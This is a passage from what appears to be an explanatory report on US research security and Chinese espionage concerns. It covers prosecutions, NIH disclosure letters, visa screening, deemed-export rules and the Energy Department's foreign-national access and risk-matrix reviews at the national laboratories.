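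Investigations appear to have increased even without a formal revival. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reported in June that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped others at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher's clients are not a national sample, but the government does not publish the number of such investigations, so accounts like his are among the few sources.

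### The National Institutes of Health letters

Most researchers who got into trouble over foreign ties never went to court. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began writing to universities and hospitals about grant holders it suspected of hiding foreign money or posts. The NIH does not employ these scientists, so it asked each institution to investigate. It could also bar the scientist from its grants. *Ex-Emory neuroscientist pleads guilty; fired Cleveland Clinic geneticist arrested*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, describes federal prosecutors, the FBI, the NIH and university officials working together on such cases.

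In June 2020 Michael Lauer, the NIH official in charge of research grants, reported on 189 scientists at 87 institutions. About 70 percent had failed to disclose a foreign grant, and 54 percent had failed to disclose membership in a talent program. In 93 percent of the cases the foreign money came from China. By then, 54 scientists had resigned or lost their jobs. *Pall of Suspicion*, a 2023 article by Jeffrey Mervis in *Science*, reported that the NIH had written to institutions about 246 scientists and that 103 of them had lost their jobs.

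These numbers are much larger than those from the courts, and most of the violations seem to have been real, in that the researcher had left something off a form. Some omissions may also have led to losses for the United States, since a scientist who secretly runs a second laboratory in China could be carrying over ideas from the first. But the NIH was checking disclosures and did not establish how often that had happened. Job losses are also a poor measure of guilt, because a university that fears losing its federal funding has a strong reason to dismiss a scientist before anyone has proved much. The Cleveland Clinic fired the geneticist Qing Wang in 2020, and prosecutors dropped the criminal case the following year.

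The NIH supports more than 300,000 researchers, so the 246 scientists amount to fewer than one in 1,000. The true share with undisclosed ties could be higher, because the NIH followed up on suspicions rather than checking a random sample. No comparable count is public for the national laboratories.

### Lists of known spying

The most cited list of Chinese espionage comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 2023 edition lists 224 publicly reported incidents against the United States since 2000. It excludes spying on American companies and people inside China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods to China, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of taking intellectual property. Nearly half of the incidents involved hacking, and 54 percent involved attempts to acquire commercial technology.

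CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) counts incidents, which can be almost any size. In one early entry, three people set up a joint venture with a Beijing company to steal trade secrets from the telephone equipment maker Lucent. In another, Chinese hackers took data on nuclear weapons tests and designs from a naval weapons station in California in 2003. Each counts as one incident, though the second was presumably far more harmful.

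In that edition of the CSIS list, 74 percent of 152 dated incidents fell between 2010 and 2020, and 26 percent in the decade before. CSIS cautions that the increase may partly reflect greater public attention and the government's growing willingness after 2007 to name China as the culprit, rather than more spying.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration, used different rules and reached a very different total of 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, or about 50 a year. It counted people and included spies for any country who targeted either the government or private organizations. Of the 1,485 spies, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. It concluded that the danger did not justify banning travel and immigration from China, but did justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing law.

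Neither list can show how common theft is at the laboratories, because both combine cases from offices, factories, military bases and computer networks, and neither compares the number of spies with the number of people who had access and did nothing wrong.

### A rough rate for the laboratories

From December 1999, when a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, to 2024, the laboratories' public record includes five prominent cases: Lee, the Mascheronis, Jianyu Huang, Turab Lookman and the Idaho employee with the reactor software. That is about one case every five years. If fiscal 2023 was typical, with roughly 40,000 foreign accesses a year, there was about one known case for every 200,000 accesses.

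This calculation mixes two groups, because only the Idaho employee might have been a foreign national. Counting only that employee's case, there was at most one known case per million foreign accesses. The table also shows how the rate would change if the authorities had found and disclosed only a small share of the thefts.

| Cases counted | Number over 25 years | Foreign accesses per case |
|---|---|---|
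| All five known cases | 5 | 200,000 |
| Those that might involve a foreign national | 1 at most | At least 1 million |
| All five, if the public record holds one case in 10 | 50 | 20,000 |
| All five, if the public record holds one case in 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, since nobody knows what share of thefts is discovered. A person who copies a file they are allowed to read may leave no obvious trace, and the laboratory still has the original. Even when investigators find something, the laboratory may end the person's access, or the government may cancel a visa, without any public record. The known cases therefore give a minimum for wrongdoing of this kind, but not quite for theft, because some of them, such as Lookman's, may not have involved any loss.

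The list of five cases is also incomplete. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to revealing classified information to Chinese scientists in 1985. The authorities took 12 years to bring that case, so some thefts from the past decade could still be unknown to the public.

Classified evidence could raise the count further. Prosecutors sometimes avoid a trial because it would expose secrets or intelligence sources, and the FBI may prefer to watch suspected spies rather than arrest them. The thefts that Paul Dabbar described to senators match no public case. If there were ten such thefts, the total would rise to 15, or about one case per 67,000 foreign accesses. Classified evidence can also weaken an allegation. Intelligence agencies, for example, were more cautious than the Cox committee about what China had stolen.

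A low rate of theft would not by itself show that the laboratories are secure enough, because one stolen warhead design could matter more than hundreds of stolen files on battery chemistry.

### The dispute over the size of the threat

The FBI and the congressional committees that deal with China believe the known cases are a small part of a very large problem. In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. The investigations covered companies and hackers as well as laboratories, and an investigation is only a suspicion. Still, there were far more of them than the 77 cases in the China Initiative database.

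In June 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, said Chinese espionage and influence operations had grown in scale and sophistication over the past decade. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, put the transfer of wealth to China at about $600 billion a year. He said prosecutors find theft cases hard to win even when the evidence is overwhelming.

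The $600 billion figure matches the high end of a 2017 estimate by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group. The low end was $225 billion, and the estimate included counterfeit goods and pirated software from around the world. The figure is therefore little use for judging losses from research laboratories, which mostly do not sell products that anyone could counterfeit.

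Supporters of the China Initiative also cite Department of Justice statistics. According to the House appropriators' text, which Chu and Hirono quoted to oppose it, 80 percent of economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. About 60 percent of trade secret cases had at least some connection to China. These figures are good evidence that China is the leading suspect, but they do not show how many Chinese researchers steal anything, because they cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring.

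The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also sees a broad campaign. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), it treats hacking, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration as parts of a single Chinese system, but accepts that the movement of talented people is legitimate and can help innovation. Disguised transfers are difficult to tell from ordinary collaboration, and disclosure forms became the government's main tool for doing so.

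Critics argue that prosecutors then mistook bad paperwork for spying. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told the June hearing that most China Initiative cases involved no espionage charge. He and Ro Khanna of California, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that the Chinese government poses a real threat but objected to suspicion based on ancestry.

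Studies of prosecutions offer some support for that objection. Kim (2021) examined cases under the 1996 law in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, a study for the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. People of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, according to Guo (2021) in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*. One explanation is that prosecutors bring weaker cases against them.

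Andrew Kim's earlier article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, acknowledges the limits of such data. A defendant who is not convicted of espionage may still be guilty of it. The study also could not rule out that Chinese Americans were committing three times as much espionage as before 2009, which would explain the increase in charges against them. Settling the question would require knowing who had stolen secrets, including people who were never caught.

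Some disclosure failures can reasonably be prosecuted as security matters, because theft is hard to prove and someone with a nuclear weapons clearance who lies about a foreign employer is a risk even if no document goes missing. That reasoning fits Lookman much better than Tao, a university chemist whose research was meant for publication. The critics have a strong argument about the academic cases, which do little to show that theft is common. But those cases provide almost no evidence of how much theft investigators miss, which is what worries the FBI.

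### Proposals to widen the law

In 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed making theft easier to prosecute. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes three relevant sections of the annual intelligence bill.

Section 808 would remove the time limit for prosecuting certain espionage offenses. That could matter for laboratory cases that take many years to surface.

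The Economic Espionage Act defines a "foreign instrumentality" as an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Section 810 of the bill would add any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a scientist stole a trade secret for a private battery company in Shenzhen, prosecutors could charge economic espionage without proving that the Chinese government substantially owned, controlled or sponsored the company. The scientist could face up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft.

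Section 811 repeats that change and adds two new crimes, sending trade secrets out of the country without authorization and inciting others to steal them. It would also extend US jurisdiction over these offenses. The ban on sending secrets abroad could apply to an insider even if prosecutors could not show who received the files, but its reach would depend on what they had to prove about the person's intent.

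None of this would make it a crime to publish fundamental research or take general skills to a job in China. But prosecutors could charge economic espionage in some cases where they now charge ordinary trade secret theft, so the official number of espionage cases could rise even if no more research was being stolen.

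## Visa screening and export controls on shared knowledge

Prosecutors usually act after research has left the laboratory. Two federal checks apply earlier and are separate from any laboratory review. The State Department decides whether a foreign scientist gets a visa, and export control law limits what technology colleagues may share with that scientist, even inside the United States.

### How a consulate screens a scientist

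A Chinese physicist who wants to study or work in the United States applies for a visa at a US consulate. Students apply for F visas, many visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers use J (exchange visitor) visas, and employers can sponsor professional staff for H-1B visas. A consular officer interviews the applicant and can ask for a résumé, a research plan and details of who is paying.

Immigration law bars anyone who a consular officer reasonably believes is coming to spy, commit sabotage or break export laws. Few consular officers can tell whether a thesis on heat-resistant ceramics would help someone build a missile, so they compare the applicant's field with the Technology Alert List, which covers subjects with possible weapons uses. If the field raises a concern, the officer requests a security advisory opinion from Washington. The State Department calls the version for technology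 cases Visas Mantis.

An older edition of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* gives the review four aims: to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles, to restrain the buildup of destabilizing conventional weapons in certain regions, to keep arms and sensitive dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from terrorists and the states that sponsor them, and to preserve the US lead in militarily critical technologies. According to its guidance for officers, the list of fields is not exhaustive, so an unlisted field can still lead to a review.

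Reviewers ask whether the applicant could gain access to sensitive technology with military uses and might then export it illegally, according to an immigration law firm's *More Chinese Student Visa Applicants Will Be Subject to Security-Related Delays* (Law and Border). The government does not publish which fields trigger the check. The application stays on hold until Washington replies, and the officer then issues or refuses the visa.

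Few visa refusals openly cite espionage, sabotage or technology transfer. In fiscal 2024 officers found 136 applications for temporary visas ineligible on these grounds, across all nationalities, according to the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*. They found about 3 million ineligible because the applicant had not shown that they qualified for a temporary visa. The State Department (2025) told officers in a cable to use this second ground whenever they were not "personally and completely satisfied" that an applicant's activities would match the visa. An officer with a vague worry about technology can therefore refuse a visa without proving anything about espionage, and the refusal will not be counted among the 136.

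Since June 2018, officers have also been able to limit visas to one year for Chinese citizens in certain sensitive subjects, as Mitch Ambrose of the science policy service FYI reported. Before that, Chinese students could receive visas valid for five years. The government did not name the subjects, but reports at the time suggested robotics, aeronautics and advanced manufacturing. A visa only controls entry, so students can stay in the country after it expires. A doctoral student on a six-year degree needs to renew it only to return from a trip abroad, such as going home for a funeral, and may then face a new review and a long wait.

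### Proclamation 10043

The advisory review examines applicants one at a time, but in May 2020 *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) barred a whole group of Chinese nationals seeking F or J visas for study or research above the undergraduate level. It excludes applicants who receive money from an organization in China that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy, and those who work, study or do research for such an organization or have ever done so. The proclamation defines the strategy as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use.

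It exempts green card holders, spouses of US citizens and of green card holders, and people in fields that officials decide would not help the strategy. Officials can also admit someone in the national interest. The disqualifying tie has no time limit, so a degree from 15 years ago can count, and officers need no evidence that the applicant has done or plans to do anything wrong.

Applicants cannot easily tell in advance whether the rule covers them. The State Department did not publish its criteria for deciding which Chinese organizations fall under the rule. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* says that students who were refused visas thought officers had based the decisions on their earlier enrollment at certain Chinese universities. Law and Border reports that the State Department named some covered fields, including semiconductors, quantum computing,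 aerospace, advanced nuclear technology and AI, but that the government has not disclosed which fields are exempt.

The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the proclamation's first four months. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the proclamation would probably affect a few thousand people a year, depending on how officials applied it. Officers refused 1,964 visas under it in fiscal 2021, equal to about 2 percent of the visas issued to Chinese students, according to Voice of America.

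Later numbers are less clear because the State Department's table for fiscal 2024 combines all presidential proclamations that suspend entry into one total of 1,102 findings for temporary visas. Refusals under Proclamation 10043 cannot have exceeded that total, so they appear to have fallen by at least 44 percent in three years. Officers may have become more lenient, or students from the affected universities may have stopped applying. The statistics do not count people who never applied, so they understate the rule's effect.

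The proclamation has no expiration date, and President Biden left it in place. It does not cover H-1B visas. A Chinese engineer it bars from a postdoctoral post on a J visa could in principle take a similar job on an H-1B, though a security review might still stop them.

### Policy toward Chinese students since 2025

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 that the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students who had Communist Party connections or studied in "critical fields", and would examine future applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. A State Department spokesperson said the government would not tolerate theft of US research, the public radio station WUTC (2025) reported. The party has about 100 million members, so the criterion of party connections alone could cover many students.

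Trump then changed his position and said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The opinion article *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026) urged him to reverse that decision, arguing that universities offer enormous opportunities for espionage.

Student visas issued to Chinese nationals still fell 34 percent, to 40,034 from 61,075 in 2024, according to LaChance (2026) in *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*. The figures come from a study by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration, and cover May to August 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). Security policy explains only part of the decline. The State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews worldwide for about three weeks during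 those months, and visas for Indian students fell even more steeply.

It is also unclear how far Rubio's plan to revoke visas went. The State Department said in August 2026 that it had revoked 175,000 visas since January 2025, mostly from people accused of crimes, according to FOX6's *Trump’s State Department revoked 175,000 visas since January 2025* (2026). That total covers every kind of visa, so it does not show how many Chinese researchers lost theirs. The Secretary of State can revoke a visa at any time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* explains.

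In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to limit how long foreign students and exchange visitors could stay. They may ordinarily remain as long as they follow the terms of their visas. According to Rahman's *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, the new rule would have admitted most of them for no more than four years, required an extension for longer stays and restricted changes of program. University associations and labor unions sued. F. Dennis Saylor, a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked the rule in September, before it took effect, and struck it down on November 16.

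Saylor wrote that the rule would prevent stays long enough for a doctorate, according to *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026), a report on 中国侨网, a Chinese news site for Chinese people overseas. The government had already appealed, apparently against the September order. For now, Chinese doctoral students can finish a long degree without asking the government for more time.

Congress is divided over how much screening is enough. The House Select Committee on China's *From PhD to PLA* (People's Liberation Army) says American universities admit thousands of Chinese nationals each year with academic ties to China's military and defense industry. It blames the State Department under Biden for approving their visas and calls for stricter eligibility rules. Maria Zuber, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-chaired a research security panel created by Congress, told lawmakers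 in 2025 that the benefits of admitting Chinese students outweigh the risks. She cited the large share who stay after graduating, according to the American Institute of Physics. The committee's count covers people with a tie of some kind and does not show that they took anything.

The National Vetting Center helps agencies check visa applicants against government records, with support from a unit of the intelligence agencies. In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said it was concerned about how much support the center was getting, given China's efforts to reach and possibly steal sensitive academic research. It directed the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine the unit's role in vetting Chinese applicants for student and research visas and to brief the committee within 180 days. The committee did not publish examples of people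 whom better intelligence would have stopped. The audit could show whether officers are missing useful information, which cannot be determined from the refusal figures.

### The deemed export rule

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The release can happen through an email, a conversation, or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. It requires a license if sending the same information to the person's country would require one.

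The Commerce Department controls dual-use technology, the State Department controls military technology, and the Department of Energy's Part 810 regulation covers civilian nuclear technology. None of these rules treats US citizens, green card holders, refugees, or people granted asylum as foreign. The Department of Energy's rules on laboratory access are stricter, so a laboratory may have to review a green card holder's access even though sharing export-controlled technology with that person needs no license.

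The agencies also determine nationality differently. The Commerce Department considers a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department, under its military export rule, considers every citizenship the person has ever held.

| Person living in the United States | Proclamation 10043 | Commerce Department rule | State Department military rule | Energy Department access rules |
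|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | Covered if a graduate student with a disqualifying tie | Chinese | Chinese | Foreign national, treated as Chinese |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Foreign national, treated as Chinese |
| Canadian citizen, born in Shanghai and formerly a Chinese citizen | Not covered | Canadian | Canadian and Chinese | Foreign national, treated as Chinese |
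| US citizen born in Shanghai | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The most important exclusion is for fundamental research, which puts the principle of NSDD-189 into export law. Under the Commerce Department's version, technology that arises from research is outside the controls if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may briefly review a draft to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but it may not hold a veto over publication.

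The exclusion covers the results of the research but not controlled technology that someone brings into the project. The State Department's version is narrower because it refers to research at accredited universities, so national laboratories have a weaker claim to it.

### One student, two projects

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa joins a project at an American university on ceramic coatings that resist extreme heat. The group plans to publish everything, and its grant has no secrecy terms, so the student can learn the methods, analyze the data and discuss the results with colleagues without an export license, even if the findings would interest an engine maker in China.

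A year later, an aerospace company hires the same group to test a coating for its turbine blades. The company sends design data that the Commerce Department controls for export to China. The contract requires the group to keep the data secret and lets the company block publication. The university now needs a license before the student opens the file or sees a colleague sketch the design on a whiteboard. Because the company can block publication, the results are no longer exempt from export controls, and the university has to check whether they are controlled.

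The secrecy terms alone would not have created the license requirement, because the student could usually have seen confidential data that were not export-controlled. The student would still have needed a license to read the controlled file even if the company had allowed full publication of the results. A classmate with a green card would not have needed one in either case, and a Canadian classmate might not have.

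The university can apply for the license, keep the student away from the controlled part of the work, or turn down the contract. If the data concerned a military engine, the State Department's rule would apply, and the department has a policy of denying such licenses for China.

J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with controlled data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth was an American citizen, and prosecutors did not have to show that either student had passed the data to a foreign government.

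### What the two checks miss

A consular officer judges the research plan in a visa application, but the plan can change after the visa is issued. The student in the example could have received a visa for the publishable project and joined the company's project a year later without another consular review. The State Department does not automatically learn of such a change, so the university has to notice that a license is now necessary. An employer petitioning for an H-1B worker must state on the petition whether the job will require an export license, but student and exchange visas involve no such statement.

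Neither visa screening nor export controls detect recruitment after arrival. Turab Lookman was already a US citizen working at Los Alamos when the Thousand Talents Program recruited him, so he needed no visa, and his colleagues needed no license to share technology with him. The permanent staff whom Strider traced from Los Alamos to Chinese talent programs had also gone through any visa screening years earlier.

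Remote users of a laboratory's supercomputers do not need a visa. Export law still applies to them, but it relies on researchers and their employers to recognize controlled technology and ask for permission, and someone who intends to steal the technology will not ask.

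## How the Energy Department reviews a request for access

Before a foreign scientist can enter a national laboratory, even with a visa, the laboratory must file an access request under Order 142.3C, which the Department of Energy approved on March 31, 2026. The laboratory or the department's local site office decides most requests. Requests for nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus to work in certain advanced fields go to an Under Secretary, one of the department's most senior officials.

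An order binds a laboratory's contractor once it is part of the contract. At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, the new order replaced the previous version on April 2, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

### What a request contains

Every foreign national has a host, a laboratory employee responsible for that person's activities there. The request must state what information or technology the person would use and whether any of it is a sensitive subject. It must also give the areas of the site the person would enter, the reason for the access, the department program it would help, and the start and end dates. Staff enter all this in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), the department's national database of access requests.

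The rest of the paperwork depends on the person's ties to other countries. A researcher with no ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism provides a CV. It must list every job since age 18 and every degree, with no gaps in the past 10 years. A researcher who does have such ties fills in a longer questionnaire, which asks for:

- jobs over the past 10 years, the current supervisor and, for recent PhDs, the doctoral adviser
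- all publications and coauthors, all patents, and the journals the person has reviewed papers for
- whoever is paying for the person's work in the United States
- any money from a country of risk's government in the past seven years, including through talent programs
- any service in such a country's military, intelligence or security agencies
- any immediate family members who work for such a government

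The researcher also signs a statement that the information is complete and that it is "material" to the department's decision. That word could matter in court, because Feng Tao, the Kansas chemist, won his appeal by arguing that his false statement was not material. A scientist who lied on a laboratory access form would find that defense harder to use.

The questions about talent programs go only to people who have ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism. A French physicist who took money from a Chinese program until last year, but no longer works for anyone in China, would probably submit only a CV, which might not list the payments.

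### The country categories

The Sensitive Countries List has three categories, and a person with ties to several countries comes under the strictest one that applies.

| Category | Countries | Indices check | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsors of terrorism | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, as of December 2025 | Before access | Two years |
| Countries of risk | Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Before access | Two years |
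| Other designated countries | Include South Korea | Before access, except for many facility users | Two years |
| Countries not on the list | All others, including Canada | Only for sensitive subjects or more secure areas | Four years, or two for sensitive subjects or more secure areas |

Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China. Anyone with a Berkeley Lab email address can find the full list on a shared drive.

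### Indices checks and counterintelligence review

An indices check is a search of US government security and intelligence records for information about a person. The department's intelligence office coordinates the checks, and each is valid for two years. A check can only find what the agencies already have on record, so a clean result for a 26-year-old who has never left China may mean little.

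The agencies must finish the check before nationals of countries of risk or state sponsors of terrorism can begin their access. The same rule applies to nationals of other designated countries unless they are coming to do research under a user agreement at an eligible science or energy facility. Those users can start while the check is still under way.

Nationals of unlisted countries need a check only if they will work on a sensitive subject or enter an area more secure than a property protection area, where the laboratory controls entry mainly to protect equipment and buildings. If the subject is sensitive but the site does no classified work, they too can start before the check is finished.

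In exceptional cases, a consultation with a counterintelligence officer can replace a finished check if the head of the department's site office and the senior counterintelligence officer agree that the circumstances justify it. Laboratories cannot use this exception to hire someone. They must wait 60 days before using it for a national of a state sponsor of terrorism, or for a country-of-risk national who wants access to restricted research.

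Local counterintelligence officers advise on every request for a national of a country of risk. They also review requests for nationals of other designated countries, except at user facilities. They consult a tiered list of "organizations of concern", which the department considers intelligence risks.

Under the order, these officers cannot veto a request. If the laboratory's approving official disagrees with their assessment, the head of the site office decides. If the head of the site office also disagrees with them, the dispute goes to headquarters and can go as high as an Under Secretary. In practice the officers may have more power, since Berkeley Lab tells its staff that the local counterintelligence office conducts the final review and must sign off before anyone gets access.

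### Who can approve, host and supervise

The head of the site office can delegate approval to the laboratory director, who can pass it on to other employees. Everyone who approves access must be a US citizen. The Secretary of Energy, the Deputy Secretary or an Under Secretary must make the first decision on access for nationals of state sponsors of terrorism who do not have green cards. The laboratory can then approve extensions.

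A host must understand the visitor's work well enough to know what the visitor is doing, and must report suspicious activity. The order tells laboratories to keep the number of visitors per host reasonable. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* sets the limit at 20 on site at once, though a host would find it hard to watch that many closely.

Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism may not host any foreign national. Nationals of countries of risk may not host anyone from a country on the Sensitive Countries List. A Chinese group leader with a green card can therefore host a Canadian but not a South Korean, while a Chinese-born colleague who has become a US citizen can host both. Nationals of any listed country also need a two-year waiver to directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a security clearance.

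### Time limits and renewal

Approval lasts up to two years for nationals of listed countries and for anyone who works on a sensitive subject or in a more secure area. For others, the limit is four years. Access ends earlier if the person loses lawful immigration status.

Berkeley Lab repeats its review of foreign staff every two years, or earlier if their appointments change. Those who fail lose their access and their jobs. Approval at one laboratory does not carry over to another.

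Between reviews, foreign nationals must report a change of employment within 30 days. If a laboratory learns something important about a person who already has access, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke that access. After a suspension, it has another 45 days to make a final decision.

### The Science and Technology Risk Matrix

In December 2018 the department's deputy secretary ordered a list of emerging research that neither classification nor export controls protected. That list became the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which the laboratories' chief research officers update with the department. It covers six fields and applies only to dealings with countries of risk. The current version, the Department of Energy's *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), took effect in April. The countries of risk now include Belarus, which was not among them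 in the department's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022).

The matrix sorts research into three colors. Green research needs no extra protection. Yellow research is on a watch list, and each laboratory decides how to control it. Red research is restricted because sharing it with a country of risk without proper vetting could seriously harm US interests. The main concern is economic competition, so research on better batteries can be red even if it has no military use.

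The published tables have green and yellow columns but no red one. The accompanying text describes some red research, and readers can guess at more from the limits of the yellow column.

| Field | Green | Yellow | What is public about red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Devices with up to 2,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer | System designs with up to 20,000 qubits | Presumably larger systems |
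| Supercomputing | Open-source software, early concepts | Detailed laboratory designs that nobody has built | Joint design work with chipmakers before a product's release |
| Artificial intelligence | Basic research on algorithms | Models built on yellow data | Research that trains models on restricted data |
| Batteries | Basic understanding of how they work | Small test cells that match the best existing technology | More mature technology that beats the best on at least one measure |
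| Bioscience | Research on publicly available crop varieties | Pilot-scale field tests | Companies' best crop lines before commercial release |
| Accelerators | Basic research | Prototypes close to commercial use | Little beyond general principles |

Most research does not reach the red category, because early-stage work and small prototypes are typically not mature enough. Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* states that most research at the laboratory is not restricted under the matrix. According to the text accompanying the matrix, the best quantum devices of 2025 had just over 1,000 qubits and made about one error per 1,000 operations, both within the green range. Green research can still need an export license, because the Commerce Department controls some quantum computers with as few as 34 qubits.

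Reviewers have a lot of discretion. The AI guidance refers to "order of magnitude" improvements but deliberately leaves reviewers to decide what that means, so a doubling might be enough in one case while another requires a tenfold gain. The battery guidance is inconsistent about when a mature technology becomes red, first setting the threshold at beating the best existing batteries on some measure, then at approaching that standard without yet meeting it. Two laboratories could therefore reasonably give the same battery different colors. The department asks laboratories on joint projects to coordinate.

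Red research is still unclassified, and the laboratories expect to publish it eventually. Each project needs a plan for controlling access, and draft papers carry a restrictive marking until the laboratory clears them for release.

The accelerator guidance also warns against too many restrictions. It estimates that only about 1,000 people worldwide specialize in superconducting radio-frequency technology, which uses very cold metal cavities to accelerate particles. The United States does not train enough of these specialists, and the guidance calls non-citizens "vital" to the research.

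### How a request reaches an Under Secretary

When a national of a country of risk seeks access to red research, the request goes through an enhanced review:

1. The laboratory and the site office determine that the research is restricted.
2. The head of the site office decides whether to pursue the request. A refusal ends it.
3. The laboratory explains in writing how the access would benefit the United States.
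4. The department's intelligence office and other intelligence agencies vet the person, using the questionnaire and an indices check. The department recommends allowing at least 45 days.
5. The headquarters officials responsible for the research program and for the laboratory say whether they agree.
6. An Under Secretary, or someone the Under Secretary has chosen, makes the final decision.

A refusal at the second step comes before the laboratory submits the request through the standard process, so FACTS might never record it as a denial. Scientists may also drop an application because they expect the site office to reject it. A low number of denials would therefore not show that the department lets most people into restricted research.

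An Under Secretary can also approve whole categories of requests, such as those under an agreement between governments.

### The exemption for facility users

Researchers working under a user agreement do not need the Risk Matrix review, even if their research is in a red area. This exemption covers user facilities belonging to the department's science, nuclear energy, and critical minerals and energy innovation offices, but not the national security laboratories. Users from countries of risk still need the questionnaire, a completed indices check and advice from counterintelligence officers, and export controls apply.

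There is a good case for treating users differently. Many bring their own samples, measure them with a shared instrument and take the data home. The laboratory gives them time on a machine rather than access to its own unpublished inventions. Having an Under Secretary review each of thousands of users would also be slow, and many experiments take only a few days.

However, the exemption depends on the type of agreement rather than on the research. A Chinese scientist who wanted a laboratory job improving an advanced battery might need an Under Secretary's approval, while another Chinese scientist could test a similar battery there as a user without that approval. Users may also work with laboratory staff who know far more than they have published.

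According to the matrix's guidance, a large allocation of time on one of the fastest supercomputers can give someone a competitive advantage even if the calculations are not sensitive. The guidance recommends background screening of foreign users, which the department's supercomputing centers already do. But because of the exemption, nobody has to weigh that advantage under the matrix.

Facility use was the largest category in Cotton and Lee's fiscal 2025 figures for Chinese nationals. If most of that use took place at science laboratories under user agreements, the department's main control on emerging technology did not cover the largest group.

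### The move to approval before arrival

The department has not always required checks to be finished before it grants access. In March 2010, Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman dropped that requirement for many nationals of sensitive countries in *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments* (Poneman, 2010). The change covered public and property protection areas, except property protection areas at the national security laboratories, as long as the visitor would not see sensitive information.

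The department largely reversed that policy in late 2025. Berkeley Lab told staff that anyone from a listed country visiting on or after December 8 would need the department's approval before arriving, and that new employees from those countries would need it before their start date. In *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*, Young (2025) told colleagues at the Virginia accelerator laboratory on December 19 that vetting for nationals of countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism would take 45 days instead of seven. The March 2026 order also requires checks to be finished before access begins.

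Berkeley Lab now asks for requests 60 calendar days before someone from a listed country visits or starts an appointment, and in August 2026 it said reviews were taking almost that long. The lab cannot speed up the reviews, and hosts receive no updates until the decision. The lab's older guidance gave a typical processing time of about 10 business days and advised staff to allow up to 20.

Even an on-site job interview needs approval, so the laboratory suggests interviewing candidates by video during the review. Some groups submit the request as soon as they have screened the applications. Each visit needs a new request, although one request can cover several visits within two weeks.

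The rules tightened again on September 1, 2026, this time for visitors from countries not on the list. Berkeley Lab had not previously put these visitors through its foreign access process (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Their hosts must now submit a request with a CV, visa details and other information. The laboratory takes about 21 days to process the request, but the visitors do not have to wait for the department's approval.

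Public events are exempt, and the new rules do not change how Berkeley Lab holds off-site events. A group that cannot wait 60 days for a speaker could hold an open seminar at a nearby university instead.

### Four applicants at one laboratory

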